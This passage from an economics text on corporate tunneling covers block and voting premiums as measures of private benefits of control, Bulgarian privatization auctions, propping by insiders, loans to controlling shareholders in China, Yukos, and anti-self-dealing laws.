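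Adelphia would have been harder to catch this way because it had unreported debt, and an auditor cannot simply ask for confirmation of a loan that is missing from the books. Someone would have had to ask the banks how much every borrower owed on the shared credit lines and compare the total with Adelphia's accounts. Nearly three months passed between the first disclosure and the bankruptcy.

Auditors are supposed to ask such questions because their reputation is worth more to them than any one client. Ferrarini and Giudici explain why this incentive can fail. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, provided only about 1 percent of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, but it was the main client of the partner in charge. The partner therefore had much to lose by upsetting Enron, even though approving false accounts put the whole firm at risk.

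The penalties for careless auditing were also small or unlikely. Italian law made auditors liable to investors, but Ferrarini and Giudici found only six cases about auditors' liability in the country's law journals, the earliest decided in 1992. Satyam and its auditors together paid $16 million to settle with the SEC. Fortune's *SEC settles billion dollar fraud for 16 million* (2011) put this at less than 2 cents for every dollar of false cash. The auditors denied any intentional wrongdoing. In 2018, nine years after the confession, India's regulator barred Price Waterhouse firms from auditing listed companies for two years, but an appeals tribunal overturned the ban in 2019.

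## How much insiders usually take: block premiums, voting premiums and direct estimates

Parmalat and the Russian oil companies became famous because their outside owners lost so much, so they are a poor guide to what controlling insiders usually take. Ordinary taking is also hard to observe. Dyck and Zingales (2002) point out in *Private Benefits of Control* that an insider can keep company money for himself only when outsiders would struggle to prove it in court. Economists therefore look at what people pay for control and infer what it brings them.

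Private benefits of control are whatever the controlling party enjoys and does not share with the other owners. They include the proceeds of tunneling, but also perks, the pleasure of running a company, and business opportunities an insider hears about at work and pursues through another firm. Dyck and Zingales doubt that pleasure alone could explain premiums of millions of dollars.

### What buyers pay for a controlling block

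The buyer of a controlling block often pays more per share than the market price. In 1989, Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness proposed using the difference to estimate private benefits. The market price after the announcement reflects what small shareholders expect to receive under the new owner. He will receive the same on each of his shares, so anything extra he pays should be for benefits that only he will get. If P is the price per share in the block, M the market price after the announcement, and α the block's share of the firm, then

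block premium = α × (P − M) / M.

In January 1999, the investment company Ofer Brothers bought 53 percent of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share. The shares traded at 363 shekels after the announcement, so the buyers paid 40 percent more than the market price. Multiplying that 40 percent by the 53 percent stake gives a block premium of 21 percent, which is the value of control as a share of the whole company's market value.

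Dyck and Zingales collected data on sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. Their working paper covers 412 deals. The version published in 2004, which Claessens and Laeven (2006) reprint in *A Reader in International Corporate Finance*, covers 393 and finds an average block premium of 14 percent if every country counts equally and 10 percent if every deal does.

| Country | Deals | Average premium | Median | Highest |
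|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46 | 1% | 2% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| Malaysia | 40 | 7% | 5% | 39% |
| Poland | 4 | 13% | 12% | 28% |
| South Korea | 6 | 16% | 17% | 22% |
| Italy | 8 | 37% | 16% | 164% |
| Czech Republic | 6 | 58% | 35% | 217% |
| Brazil | 11 | 65% | 49% | 299% |

Brazil's average is the highest of the 39, and Japan's is the lowest, at −4 percent. In most of the Japanese deals, a company in financial trouble sold new shares to the buyer, who could negotiate a low price. Controlling a failing company can also bring legal liability and damage the buyer's reputation.

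The gap between Poland and the Czech Republic fits the history of their securities laws, but it is based on ten deals. One Czech deal had a premium of 217 percent, and the other five averaged about 26 percent. Block sizes also differ between countries. A British buyer who reached 30 percent had to offer the same price to all the other shareholders, so the British sample contains only blocks below 30 percent, and more than a quarter of them are between 29 and 30 percent. Across all countries, blocks with an absolute majority had premiums 9.5 percentage points higher than smaller blocks.

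### Where premiums are low

Dyck and Zingales tested which national institutions were associated with low premiums, controlling for differences between deals. In the working paper, they report how much lower the premium was when a country's score was one standard deviation better, a typical distance between a country and the average.

| Institution | Reduction in the premium (percentage points) |
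|---|---|
| Tax compliance | 10.7 |
| Accounting standards | 8.0 |
| Law enforcement | 6.8 |
| Newspaper circulation | 5.8 |
| Competition between firms | 5.5 |
| Minority shareholders' legal rights | 3.8 |

They tested each institution separately. When they put all the institutions into one regression, only tax compliance and newspaper circulation remained statistically significant. They warn against giving this result much weight, because countries with honest taxpayers tend to have good courts and accountants too, and 39 countries are too few to separate the effects.

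Tax collectors might still plausibly protect shareholders. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* describes the government as a minority shareholder in every listed company, since it claims part of the profits. Like other minority shareholders, it loses money when an insider shifts profits out through transfer pricing. But it can afford to prosecute the insider even if the case costs more than it recovers, because the example deters others. The causation could also run the other way. Widespread tunneling would lower tax compliance, because an insider who moves profits offshore hides them from the tax office as well as from shareholders.

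Two findings suggest that the premiums reflect what buyers expect to take. When listed companies bought control, their own share prices rose by 0.5 percent on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, so they do not seem to have overpaid. Dyck and Zingales also found that buyers from countries with stronger shareholder rights paid 2.6 percent less for control. This makes sense if the rules at home limit what a buyer can extract from a foreign subsidiary, but it is hard to explain if buyers are paying for the pleasure of being in charge.

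Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that private benefits were significantly lower from 1999 to 2007 than before, though investor protection still made a difference.

### What the market pays for a vote

Some companies issue two classes of shares with the same dividends but different votes. The voting premium is how much more a voting share costs than a non-voting share, as a percentage of the non-voting share's price. If a voting share trades at $10.50 and a non-voting share at $10, the voting premium is 5 percent.

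A small shareholder will never run the company, but he pays extra for a voting share because rivals for control might one day bid for it. Suppose a company has 100 voting shares and 100 non-voting shares, the non-voting shares trade at $10, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a control contest in which the winner pays an extra $5 for each voting share. Each vote is then worth about 50 cents, which explains the 5 percent premium. But control is worth $500 to the winner, or about a quarter of the company's market value. A researcher who wants to infer the value of control from the voting premium therefore has to estimate how likely a contest is and how much each vote would matter in it.

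If one family holds 51 percent of the votes and will not sell, there will be no contest for control, so the voting premium could be close to zero even if the family takes a lot. A block premium does not have this problem, because someone has bought control.

Luigi Zingales used voting premiums in a 1994 study of the Milan stock exchange, where votes sold at a substantial premium and self-dealing was pervasive. Tatiana Nenova's *The value of corporate voting rights and control* (2003) applied the method to 661 companies in 18 countries, using prices from 1997. Dyck and Zingales compared her estimates with their own. The two sets agree closely for the United States, Germany and Switzerland, and their overall correlation is 0.59. But Nenova put the value of control at 23 percent of a company's equity in both Brazil and Australia, while Dyck and Zingales found 65 percent in Brazil and 2 percent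 in Australia.

Dyck and Zingales attribute the differences between the two sets of estimates to the choice of companies. A founder has more reason to issue two classes of shares if control is worth a lot to him. Only 1 percent of listed Australian companies had two traded classes, so control was probably unusually valuable in those few. In Brazil 59 percent did, so the sample was closer to typical. How common such shares are in each country explains 76 percent of the differences, though Brazil probably accounts for much of this fit because it is extreme on both measures.

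Russia had a more unusual voting premium. Preferred shares almost always sold for less than common shares, even though the law entitled them to dividends at least as large. One possible reason is that investors expected insiders to expropriate the preferred shareholders.

### From a premium to the fraction taken

A block premium of 65 percent does not mean that the insider takes 65 percent of the firm. The premium compares private benefits with the market price, which already reflects the taking that investors expect. If V is again the firm's honest value and s the diversion rate, the market values the whole firm at (1 − s)V. If taking costs nothing and the buyer pays the full value of what he will take,

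block premium = sV / (1 − s)V = s / (1 − s).

Solving this for s gives s = premium / (1 + premium). The 14 percent average premium implies that insiders take about 12 percent of a firm's value, and Brazil's 65 percent implies 39 percent.

| Fraction taken | Block premium |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 300% |
| 90% | 900% |
| 95% | 1,900% |

The premium has no upper limit, so a near-total loss would produce an enormous premium. A small error in the market price would change that premium greatly, and one such deal could dominate a country's average. None of the 393 deals has a premium close to that size. The highest, 299 percent in a Brazilian deal, implies that the insider would take about 75 percent.

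This conversion underestimates how much insiders take if taking is expensive, because a buyer will pay only for what he expects to keep. In the model of the first section, an insider who owns half of a firm worth 100 takes 50 when k is 1, and spends 12.5 of that on the taking. He keeps 37.5, and the market values the firm at 50, so the premium is 75 percent. The conversion would give 43 percent instead of the 50 percent he takes. The same correction would raise the estimate for the Brazilian deal to about 80 percent, if the block was half the company.

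A buyer might also pay a premium because he plans to run the company better. Subtracting the market price after the announcement should remove that part of the premium, since other shareholders will benefit from the improvement too. But if investors underestimate the improvement, part of its value will look like a private benefit. Dyck and Zingales got almost the same results when they used the market price 30 days after the announcement instead of two days after, but a month may still be too short for investors to recognize the value of a reorganization that will take years.

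The measured premium can also understate the value of control when investors expect better management. If they expect a new owner to raise the share price from $10 to $11, and a desperate seller accepts $10.50, the premium is negative even if control is valuable, because the block sold for less than $11 a share. Dyck and Zingales estimate that sellers captured about two-thirds of the gains on average. The expected improvement was about 6 percent of a company's value and the average block was 37 percent of the company, so on average the premium could be at most about 2.2 points too low. Allowing for this raised the American estimate from 1.0 to 2.7 percent.

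### Deals that never reach the data

Companies where control was recently sold are not typical. In *Transfers of Corporate Control in Firms with Non-Controlling Blockholders*, Stepanov (2015) models a buyer who can negotiate with a large shareholder or make a public offer to all shareholders. In the model, buyers who can improve the company most make the public offer, and less able ones buy only the block. Dyck and Zingales had to exclude public offers, so if this model is right, their sample leaves out the best new owners. It may also leave out some of the worst insiders, because an insider who gets more out of a company than any buyer could has no reason to sell.

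Buyers also kept the price secret in a third of the deals that Dyck and Zingales found, and in 82 percent of those in the Czech Republic. Secret deals were slightly more common in countries with higher premiums, so full disclosure would probably have widened the gaps in premiums between countries.

Neither Russia nor Bulgaria is among the 39 countries. The 14 percent average therefore comes from countries where the stock market worked well enough for a control deal to have both a published price and a market price to compare it with.

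### Bulgaria's privatization auctions

Atanasov (2005), in *How much value can blockholders tunnel?*, used data from Bulgaria's mass privatization auctions to estimate the value of control where there was no established stock market. He measured how much more bidders would pay for shares that gave them control. He concludes that, without legal constraints, majority owners take more than 85 percent of a firm's value. The auctions took place before Bulgaria reformed its securities law in 2002.

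If a majority owner with 51 percent takes 85 from a firm worth 100, the remaining 15 is split among all the shareholders. He gets 7.65 of it, for a total of 92.65, and the outside owners get 7.35 instead of 49. The equivalent block premium is 567 percent, almost twice the highest in Dyck and Zingales's sample. Atanasov's figure is a lower bound, so the outside owners could have lost as much as nine-tenths of their stake's value.

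The stakes that bidders assembled are consistent with this. They clustered at 51 percent, and investment institutions mostly bought controlling positions or joined majority coalitions. Once a bidder had a majority, another share would bring him only 15 percent of its honest value, so he had little reason to buy more. In the basic model, an owner with 51 percent takes 85 percent of the firm when k is about 0.58.

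After the companies began trading, those with a majority owner sold at discounts of 40 to 60 percent relative to the others. Outside owners of the majority-owned companies could still have stood to lose 85 percent if insiders were also robbing the other companies. For example, if shares in the other companies traded at 30 percent of honest value and shares in majority-owned companies at 15 percent, the discount would be 50 percent. The auction bids also reflect what buyers expected to take, which may differ from what they later took.

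Russian share prices are harder to interpret because the low values that Black and his co-authors found reflect bad management as well as theft. The Bulgarian estimate partly avoids this problem, because bad management lowers the value of every share in a firm, while theft by a majority owner makes his shares worth more than the others.

### Following profits through Indian business groups

In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan looked for tunneling in companies' profits instead of their share prices. They studied Indian business groups, where one owner often controls many firms but gets a large share of the profits from only some.

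As in Korea, such an owner gains by moving money to the firms where his share is largest. Suppose he owns little of a steel company and most of a cement company. If a rise in steel prices should add 100 million rupees to the steel company's profits, some of that money may end up at the cement company, even though the cement market hasn't changed. If cement prices rise instead, the extra profit should stay at the cement company. A group whose firms helped one another through bad years would move money in both directions, so the direction of the transfers helps to distinguish tunneling from mutual insurance.

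They found a significant amount of tunneling. Much of it passed through non-operating items, which are gains and losses outside a firm's main business, such as interest or the proceeds of an asset sale. Transfer pricing on steel or cement would have appeared in operating profits, so these groups seem to have relied heavily on other methods.

The approach doesn't require a sale of control or a second class of shares, so it can cover firms that the premium studies miss. But it tracks only changes in profits, so it would not detect an insider who took the same sum every year or diluted the other shareholders without affecting the firm's earnings.

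## Why insiders rarely drain a firm to zero

Even during the Asian crisis, relatively few firms collapsed or lost everything to their insiders, according to Friedman and colleagues. Insiders held back partly because they could take from a surviving firm again the next year. Strong legal obstacles cannot fully explain their restraint, because shareholders in much of the region had little protection.

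### Six a year or fifty at once

Suppose an insider can take $6 million a year from a firm for as long as he controls it, or strip it now for $50 million. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $6 million a year forever is worth 6/0.08, or $75 million, so he keeps the firm running. If he also faces a 10 percent chance each year of losing control, the income is worth only 6/(0.08 + 0.10), or about $33 million, and he strips the firm.

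The insider is indifferent between stripping the firm and preserving it when his risk of losing control is 4 percent a year, which means he expects to keep control for 25 years on average. Few owners in Russia in the 1990s could have felt that secure. High interest rates also make stripping more attractive. Even an insider who is certain of keeping control will strip this firm if his discount rate is above 12 percent.

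Suppose the firm earns $10 million a year and the insider's $6 million includes his dividends. The outside owners then get $4 million a year until he strips the firm, and nothing afterward. In the basic model, their loss grows gradually as the obstacles weaken. Here it jumps from partial to total when the insider becomes slightly less secure, even if the law, his stake and the firm's business stay the same.

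### When an insider puts his own money in

An insider who values a firm's future may even pay to keep it alive, which is called propping. The one-year model in the section on the Asian crisis left this out, but Friedman and his co-authors also have a version with many years. The firm owes its lenders a fixed amount D every year, and if it can't pay, it closes. Let W be what control of the firm in later years is worth to the insider today. As before, I is the firm's funds, R the return on each dollar invested, α his share of the firm and k the strength of the obstacles. He chooses S, the amount he takes, to maximize

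α × max[0, R(I − S) − D] + S − (k/2)S² + W,

but he gets W only if the firm pays its debt. If S is negative, he is putting money in.

Take the indebted firm from that earlier section, with funds of 1, a debt of 0.65, an insider who owns 40 percent, and k = 2. Let W = 0.5.

| Return (R) | He would take, without debt | With debt, he | Firm survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.20 | takes 0.20 | Yes |
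| 1.0 | 0.30 | takes 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | takes 0.19 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | puts in 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | takes 0.50 | No |

When R is 0.8, taking 0.34 would leave the firm unable to pay its lenders, so the insider takes only what it can spare. When R is 0.6, the firm would default even if he took nothing, so he puts in just enough to prevent that. When R is 0.5, he would have to put in 0.30 to prevent default. His total cost would be 0.39, because the model makes moving money in as costly as moving it out, and subtracting that from the 0.5 he expects later leaves him 0.11. He does better by taking all he can and letting the firm fail, which gets him 0.25 after costs.

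If W were 0.3 instead of 0.5, he would also abandon the firm when R was 0.6. A greater risk of losing control lowers W, so it can lead him to loot a firm he would otherwise have rescued. A slump that investors expect to last can have the same effect, because the firm's later years are then worth less to him too.

Debt restrains this insider even though his lenders cannot seize anything. Friedman and his co-authors assume only that a firm that defaults will struggle to borrow again. Having a fixed debt payment to make leads him to take less from the firm in a moderately bad year and more in a very bad one. They suggest that this is why firms in countries with weak legal systems borrow so much, and why such countries can grow quickly and still have frequent crises.

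### Did Asian families rescue their firms?

Propping is hard to observe because shareholders do not complain about it. Friedman and his co-authors cite Thailand's CP Group, which sold its stakes in a Shanghai motorcycle company, a Chinese brewery and a Thai supermarket chain, apparently to put cash into its listed Thai companies.

Share prices during the Asian financial crisis provide broader evidence. The test relies on the assumption that a pyramid, which makes it easy to move money out of a firm, makes it equally easy to move money in. If so, debt should have worried investors less at firms in pyramids, since the controlling family could rescue them. The sample covered 305 nonfinancial firms in the five worst-hit countries between July 1997 and August 1998. After adjusting for size, industry and country, a debt ratio ten percentage points higher went with a share return about 4.4 points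 lower at firms outside pyramids, but only 1.9 points lower at firms inside them.

This is better evidence of what investors expected than of what families did. Lenders may simply have been more patient with firms that belonged to large groups. Friedman and his co-authors say that direct evidence on the size and nature of propping would be helpful.

### Loans to controlling shareholders in China

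Researchers have found evidence of both tunneling and propping in Chinese listed companies. *Tunneling through intercorporate loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2009) found that controlling shareholders used loans to siphon billions of yuan from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. *Bad News is Good News* (Bai, Liu and Song, 2004) cites a survey, published in 2002, of 130 listed firms whose controlling shareholders owed them an average of $40 million per firm, or $5.2 billion in total.

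Small shareholders could do little about the tunneling. The largest shareholder, usually the state, held 48 percent of a typical company, and the second largest held less than 10 percent. Only about 30 percent of the shares traded publicly, so nobody could take over a company by buying shares on the market. Shareholders also had almost no way to sue.

A loan also hides the loss. If a company lends its parent 100 million yuan, its accounts replace the cash with a claim on the parent for the same amount. Shareholders see no loss until the company admits that the parent will not repay. Unlike a dilutive share issue, a loan is easy to reverse. The parent can return the money if the company is in danger and worth saving.

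Monkey King, a listed company in Yichang, China, shows how little could be left when nobody returned the money taken from a firm. Its report for the first quarter of 2005 (猴王股份, 2005) lists assets of 211 million yuan and shareholders' equity of minus 646 million, so the company owed about four times what it owned. Its balance sheet for June 2005 shows 41,751 yuan in cash, or about $5,000. Almost all its other current assets were "other receivables", the item under which Chinese companies often recorded loans to their parent companies.

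These accounts show that the company was empty, but not how much its controlling shareholder had taken. Ordinary business losses also contributed. Monkey King's *2004 Annual Report* gives a net loss of about 106 million yuan and mentions the seizure of its main subsidiary's assets. Even then, the board was negotiating with creditors and looking for better assets to put into the company, which still had its stock market listing.

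### Rescuing firms threatened with delisting

A stock market listing was valuable in itself because the Chinese government rationed listings. Until early 2001, each province had a quota of companies it could list. Businesspeople in China told Bai and his co-authors that the main benefit of controlling a listed company was cheap capital from selling more shares. An insider who let his company lose its listing would therefore lose the chance to raise more money from investors.

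From 1998, the stock exchanges gave a "special treatment" (ST) label to companies in financial trouble, most often after two years of losses. A company that did not recover within about two years faced delisting. Bai and his co-authors studied the 66 firms that received the label up to 2000. From three months before the label to two years after it, the firms' shares beat the market by an average of 31.8 percentage points, a surprising result for companies in financial trouble.

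Hong Kong and Macau Industrial was one of them. After it received the label in April 2000, a company called Beijing CCID took control by trading its newspaper, the *Computer Daily of China*, for 90 million shares. The listed company reported a profit of 28 million yuan for that year, but without the newspaper's contribution of 67 million it would have lost 39 million. The stock exchange removed the label in March 2001. Over two years the shares beat the market by 59.8 percentage points.

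The rescuer was often a newcomer. In 35 of the 66 firms, the controlling shareholder changed within two years, whereas fewer than a tenth of other listed firms changed their largest shareholder between 1998 and 2000. But Bai and his co-authors also found that some existing controlling shareholders put in cash or took over debts. Local governments, which did not want to lose a listing, often invited rival rescue plans. The shares rose more at firms where other large shareholders held bigger stakes and could mount a serious challenge.

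Such a rescuer must expect to recover his money somehow. Suppose he puts in an amount I, owns a fraction α of the firm, and has a probability φ of saving it. His shares become αI more valuable, so he is out of pocket by (1 − α)I. If rivals bid away all his gain, the private benefits B that he expects from control must satisfy

φB = (1 − α)I.

The largest shareholder owned 38.6 percent on average before the label, and 38 of the 66 firms lost the label within two years. If I is 31.8 percent of the firm's value, B is about 34 percent, close to the 33.5 percent that Bai and his co-authors report. The comparable average in Dyck and Zingales's sample of control sales was 14 percent. On this reading, the outside owners' gain was what a controlling shareholder paid for the chance to tunnel later.

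The 33.5 percent figure is too low if rivals were scarce, because the rescuer then paid less than control was worth to him. It is too high if part of the rise in share prices was speculation. Bai and his co-authors reject better management as an explanation for the rise, because the firms whose shares rose most did not have higher returns on equity afterwards. But that result is also consistent with investors bidding for scarce listings without knowing how much any rescuer would put in.

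Firms with more debt had smaller gains. Heavy debt made them more expensive to save, and creditors would have limited what a rescuer could take from them later. This doesn't contradict Friedman and his co-authors, who argue that debt encourages propping. In their model, the insider props up a firm only when the shock is moderate, and these firms were already failing.

### Are the loans still a problem?

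Controlling shareholders in China still take money from listed companies, especially when the shareholders themselves are in trouble. Caixin's *How HNA's Teetering Empire Left One Listed Company Looted* (2021) describes CCOOP, a grocery chain in which the conglomerate HNA bought a controlling stake of 25.65 percent in 2003. For more than a decade, HNA used CCOOP to buy other companies across the country. HNA looted CCOOP when its own finances faltered.

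A controlling shareholder close to bankruptcy has a short horizon even if his firm is healthy. If creditors have a 50% chance of taking the firm from him each year, the $6 million annual income in the earlier example is worth only about $10 million to him.

Companies now tend to disguise such loans as purchases. Yu Mengmeng (2024), in *ST东时承认大股东占用资金 相关数额仍是谜*, reports that the driving-school company Dongfang Shishang ordered 3,179 virtual-reality simulators from a company its controlling shareholder owned. At the end of 2023, the supplier had not fully delivered 2,809 of them, worth 298 million yuan. The supplier had used most of the money to pay the controlling shareholder's debts. Dongfang Shishang admitted this only after a newspaper investigation led the Shanghai exchange to question the company.

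Insiders sometimes return the money. According to an April 2025 filing, a listed company paid 884 million yuan for bad loans in 2021, and the sellers lent the money to an affiliate of the company's controlling shareholder. By 24 April 2025 the affiliate had repaid all of it with 529 million yuan in interest, or about 12 percent a year. But shareholders had borne the risk for four years without agreeing to it.

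Under the rules, a company can lose its listing if its controlling shareholder has taken more than a certain amount and does not repay it in time. This threat works much like the debt payment in Friedman's model. It should make an insider who values the listing return the money, but have little effect on one who has already given up on the company.

Bankruptcy is not an easy way around the problem. A court needs the consent of both the securities regulator and the Supreme People's Court before it can accept a listed company's reorganization, and the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) notes that no rule limits how long this may take. Its guide for investors treats money taken by insiders as a matter to resolve before a court accepts the case.

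China's 2023 Company Law also made "shadow directors", people who direct a company from behind the scenes, liable for their actions. But *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) concludes that although the market has become good at pricing shares, it still lacks the power to deter fraud by controlling shareholders.

### Yukos after 1999

In Russia, Mikhail Khodorkovsky stopped stripping Yukos and began building it up. From late 1999, the company made the remaining outside shareholders of its subsidiaries shareholders in the parent, paid dividends and published audited accounts. By 2003 its market value had multiplied.

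His incentives had changed before his conduct did, because his group now owned more than 70 percent of Yukos and oil prices were recovering from their 1998 lows. In Friedman's model, an insider takes nothing once his share of the firm (α) times the gross return on each dollar left in it (R) reaches 1. An insider with a 70 percent stake therefore stops taking when each dollar left in the firm returns $1.43. With 36 percent, roughly the group's effective share in some subsidiaries, he stops only when it returns $2.78. Merging the subsidiaries into the parent thus gave him less reason to tunnel, but it also gave him a last chance to set the terms on which the other owners exchanged their shares.

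Part of the value that reappeared had only been hidden by transfer pricing. If Yukos's costs in 1996 were $8.50 a barrel, it earned 10 cents a barrel on its reported revenue of $8.60. At the $12.40 that Black and his co-authors thought it should have received, it would have earned $3.90, or 39 times as much, on the same output. Ending transfer pricing could therefore explain almost all of the 36-fold rise in profits that Treisman reports. The real contribution was probably smaller, because Yukos also produced more oil and the weak rouble cut its costs.

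Other value was lost or delayed. Yukos and Sibneft would have produced oil sooner if they had not cut investment in 1999. The share price also rose because investors expected less future theft.

The amount that existing outside shareholders recovered depended on which shares they held and when they sold. Those who held Yukos shares from 1998 to 2003 benefited from the recovery, but if they sold at the bottom, the buyers got the gain. More than 70 percent of the gain in Yukos went to Khodorkovsky's group. Shareholders in the subsidiaries fared worse if the 1999 share issues stood. Even if Yukos had then returned every asset and paid the full price for oil, their old shares would have been worth only 30 to 35 percent of their honest value.

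The outside owners who had waited for the recovery soon lost their money again when the state broke up Yukos, and this time the insiders lost theirs too.

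## The legal and informational conditions that separated near-total from partial losses

Insiders who expect to keep a firm usually leave some of its value to the other owners, but in several of the cases they left almost nothing. This table compares the conditions that might explain the difference. The entries are brief judgements, and the losses are measured against different baselines, so the cases can be ranked only roughly.

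| Case | Insider's cash-flow rights | Accounts | Courts | Ownership record | Insider's horizon | Who bore the loss | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looted Czech funds | Little beyond a 2% fee | Sparse | Rarely usable | Secure | Often short | Fund investors | Unmeasured, possibly near-total in the worst funds |
| Yukos subsidiaries, 1999 | About 36% | Unreliable | Corruptible | Valid, but owners could not vote | Uncertain | Minority shareholders | 65–70% from new shares alone, probably 90% or more in all |
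| Raided Russian firms | None before the raid | Made little difference | Deceived or bribed | Forged | Short | All the owners | 100%, unless they got the firm back |
| Bulgarian firms before 2002 | Often about 51% | Public until delisting | Few rules to enforce | Secure | Probably long | Minority shareholders | About 75% in formal buyouts, nearly 100% without one |
| Asian firms, 1997–98 | Often well below voting rights | Uneven | Slow | Secure | Usually long | Minority shareholders, lenders | Returns 10–20 points lower where control and ownership diverged |
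| American thrifts | Up to 100% | Inflated | Worked, but late | Secure | Until regulators stepped in | Deposit insurer | About $160 billion, partly from fraud |
| PrivatBank | Main shareholders | Hid bad loans | Worked abroad, but late | Secure | Until the state stepped in | The state | $1.8 billion in damages, $5.5 billion shortfall |
| Parmalat | About 51% | False | Worked, but late | Secure | Long, until insolvency | Lenders, shareholders | Nearly all of the shares' value, about 76% of creditors' claims |
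| Adelphia | Controlling family's stake | Left out debts | Worked, but late | Secure | Long, until the debts came out | Shareholders, lenders | Bankruptcy; amount taken unclear |
| Satyam | Small | False | Worked, but late | Secure | At risk from a takeover | Shareholders | Heavy but partial |

Wherever the loss was near-total, the outside owners could not stop the insider before the value was gone. In Russia and Bulgaria, they could often see what the insider was doing but had no court or rule that would help in time. Parmalat's investors had courts and rules but did not know what the insider was doing.

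That is close to saying that k, the strength of the obstacles, was low. The table is more useful for showing which conditions were not necessary for near-total losses. Bulgarian insiders took nearly everything while owning half the firm, and they made some of their low offers in public. Only the raiders needed a forged ownership record. Weak courts and small insider stakes also appear in cases where outside owners kept part of their money.

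Near-total losses did not require an insider with a short horizon either. An insider who expects to keep a factory has less reason to strip it, but he can still dilute the other owners or force them out. The factory then keeps running, and he collects their share of its profits too. The longer he expects to control it, the more their shares are worth to him.

A controlling insider may still hold back if he hopes to sell new shares to outsiders, as controlling families in Asia did. But Atanasov and colleagues know of no Bulgarian company that issued shares to raise money, rather than to dilute minority shareholders, before the law changed in 2002.

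False accounts can also make the loss much larger than the theft, as they did at Parmalat, because they keep lenders' money coming in.

### Honest courts that allowed tunneling

Courts judge insiders by two duties. The duty of care requires directors to act as a reasonable, prudent person would. Judges usually give them the benefit of the doubt unless someone shows that they were negligent or acted wilfully. The duty of loyalty covers conflicts of interest and forbids insiders to profit at the shareholders' expense. Under this duty, a court may ask whether a deal was fair.

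Johnson and colleagues argue that courts apply the duty of loyalty more narrowly in civil law countries such as France and Italy, which rely on detailed statutes, than in common law countries such as Britain and the United States, where judges have more freedom to develop the rules. They describe three rulings that legal scholars consider typical of how courts in France, Italy and Belgium interpreted the law.

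The Peronnet family controlled the French company Peronnet. The family set up another company, which it wholly owned, to buy land and build a warehouse with borrowed money. Peronnet rented the warehouse, and its rent repaid the loan. A minority shareholder complained that Peronnet could have built the warehouse itself. The court ruled for the family because Peronnet's sales had grown and the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose. It did not ask whether the rent was fair.

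Suppose a warehouse would add $200,000 a year to a company's profits before rent, and a fair rent is $100,000. If the company rents it from its controlling family for $150,000, it is still $50,000 better off, so the deal has a business purpose. A court applying a fairness test would also ask why the family received the extra $50,000.

In the Marcilli case, an Italian court refused to send an investigator because the controlling shareholder's influence was consistent with a policy for the whole group. Marcilli's president also ran the controlling company, and the court held that his duty was to the group. The rules on conflicts of interest applied only to formal decisions by the board or the shareholders, so they did not cover transfer pricing, which happens through everyday sales.

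Flambo, a French company, controlled Barro, a Belgian one. Barro's minority shareholders said that Flambo had withdrawn a large sum from Barro's accounts without repaying it, forced Barro to buy all the new shares Flambo issued, and taken over one of Barro's important contracts. The court held that a subsidiary could support its parent as long as this did not risk bankrupting the subsidiary. It required judicial review of further transfers but ordered no compensation for past ones.

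The bankruptcy test protects lenders better than shareholders. If a company has assets of 100 and debts of 40, its parent could take almost 60 before the company became insolvent, and that 60 is everything the shareholders own. The rulings therefore show that honest, competent judges can permit large losses, but three cases are too few to establish how often insiders took advantage of this.

### Self-dealing rules in 72 countries

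Djankov and colleagues compared countries' laws more systematically with their anti-self-dealing index, which scores the hurdles Mr. James would face in selling his trucks. Half the score covers hurdles before the deal, and half covers hurdles after it. Under the laws in force in 2003, scores ranged from 0.08 in Ecuador to 1.00 in Singapore.

| | Common law countries | Civil law countries |
|---|---|---|
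| Shareholders with no interest in the deal must approve it | 48% | 16% |
| An independent expert must review it | 48% | 24% |
| Holders of 10% can sue on the company's behalf | 90% | 67% |
| Average index score | 0.66 | 0.35 |

Countries with stricter rules had lower block premiums. After adjusting for income and court speed, a country that scored two standard deviations higher on the rules that apply before a deal had a median premium about 9 percentage points lower, a large difference given the average of 11 percent. Countries whose laws set heavier fines and prison terms for self-dealing did not have more developed stock markets.

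Scoring laws involves many disputable choices. French law, for example, requires a shareholder vote unless a deal is on "normal" terms. Djankov and his co-authors assumed that Mr. James would use this exception, although French companies almost always hold the vote in practice. Critics had already found mistakes and ambiguities in an earlier index of shareholder rights by some of the same researchers. The corrected index correlated at only 0.60 with the original and no longer predicted block premiums.

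The results also depend on which other factors the researchers control for. When they added a measure of tax evasion, the new index still predicted block premiums but not the size of stock markets. When they added disclosure rules for companies selling new shares, it predicted neither. Countries with one good rule tend to have others, so it is hard to tell which rule matters.

The index also assumes that insiders follow the disclosure and approval rules, so it does not cover frauds like Parmalat's. It does not measure enforcement either, and without enforcement the shareholder vote at Tomskneft in Russia protected nobody.

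### Bulgaria before and after 2002

The before-and-after comparison in Bulgaria is better evidence that law matters. Bulgaria's stock exchange listed 1,040 companies after the country's mass privatization in 1998. Bernard Black, one of the researchers who studied the reform, says in Kellogg Insight's *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes* that well-connected investors realized they could gain control cheaply and squeeze out minority shareholders "for next to nothing". Of the 822 companies that Atanasov and colleagues could follow to 2003, 68 percent diluted their shareholders, left the exchange, or did both.

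Most of the companies that delisted before the reform paid their minority shareholders nothing. The law required an offer at no less than the average share price of the previous three months, but 386 of the 492 companies had no trades in that time and delisted without making one. After delisting, they no longer had to send shareholders any accounts.

If the shares had traded, the insider could lower their average price by selling blocks cheaply to related parties. In seven likely examples, these sales made up 89 percent of the volume and were priced 81 percent below the other trades, which lowered the average price by about 72 percent. An earlier version of the study by Atanasov and colleagues estimates that buyout offers averaged about a quarter of what the shares were worth.

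Dilution could be almost as costly. In December 2000, when shares in the drug company Sofarma traded at about 13 leva, the company announced that it would issue 5.36 new shares at 1 lev each for every existing share. If 13 leva was the right value, each share was worth about 2.89 leva after the issue, so a shareholder who bought no new shares lost 78 percent. Existing shareholders had a right to buy the new shares but could not sell that right, and those who bought risked being bought out later at a low price.

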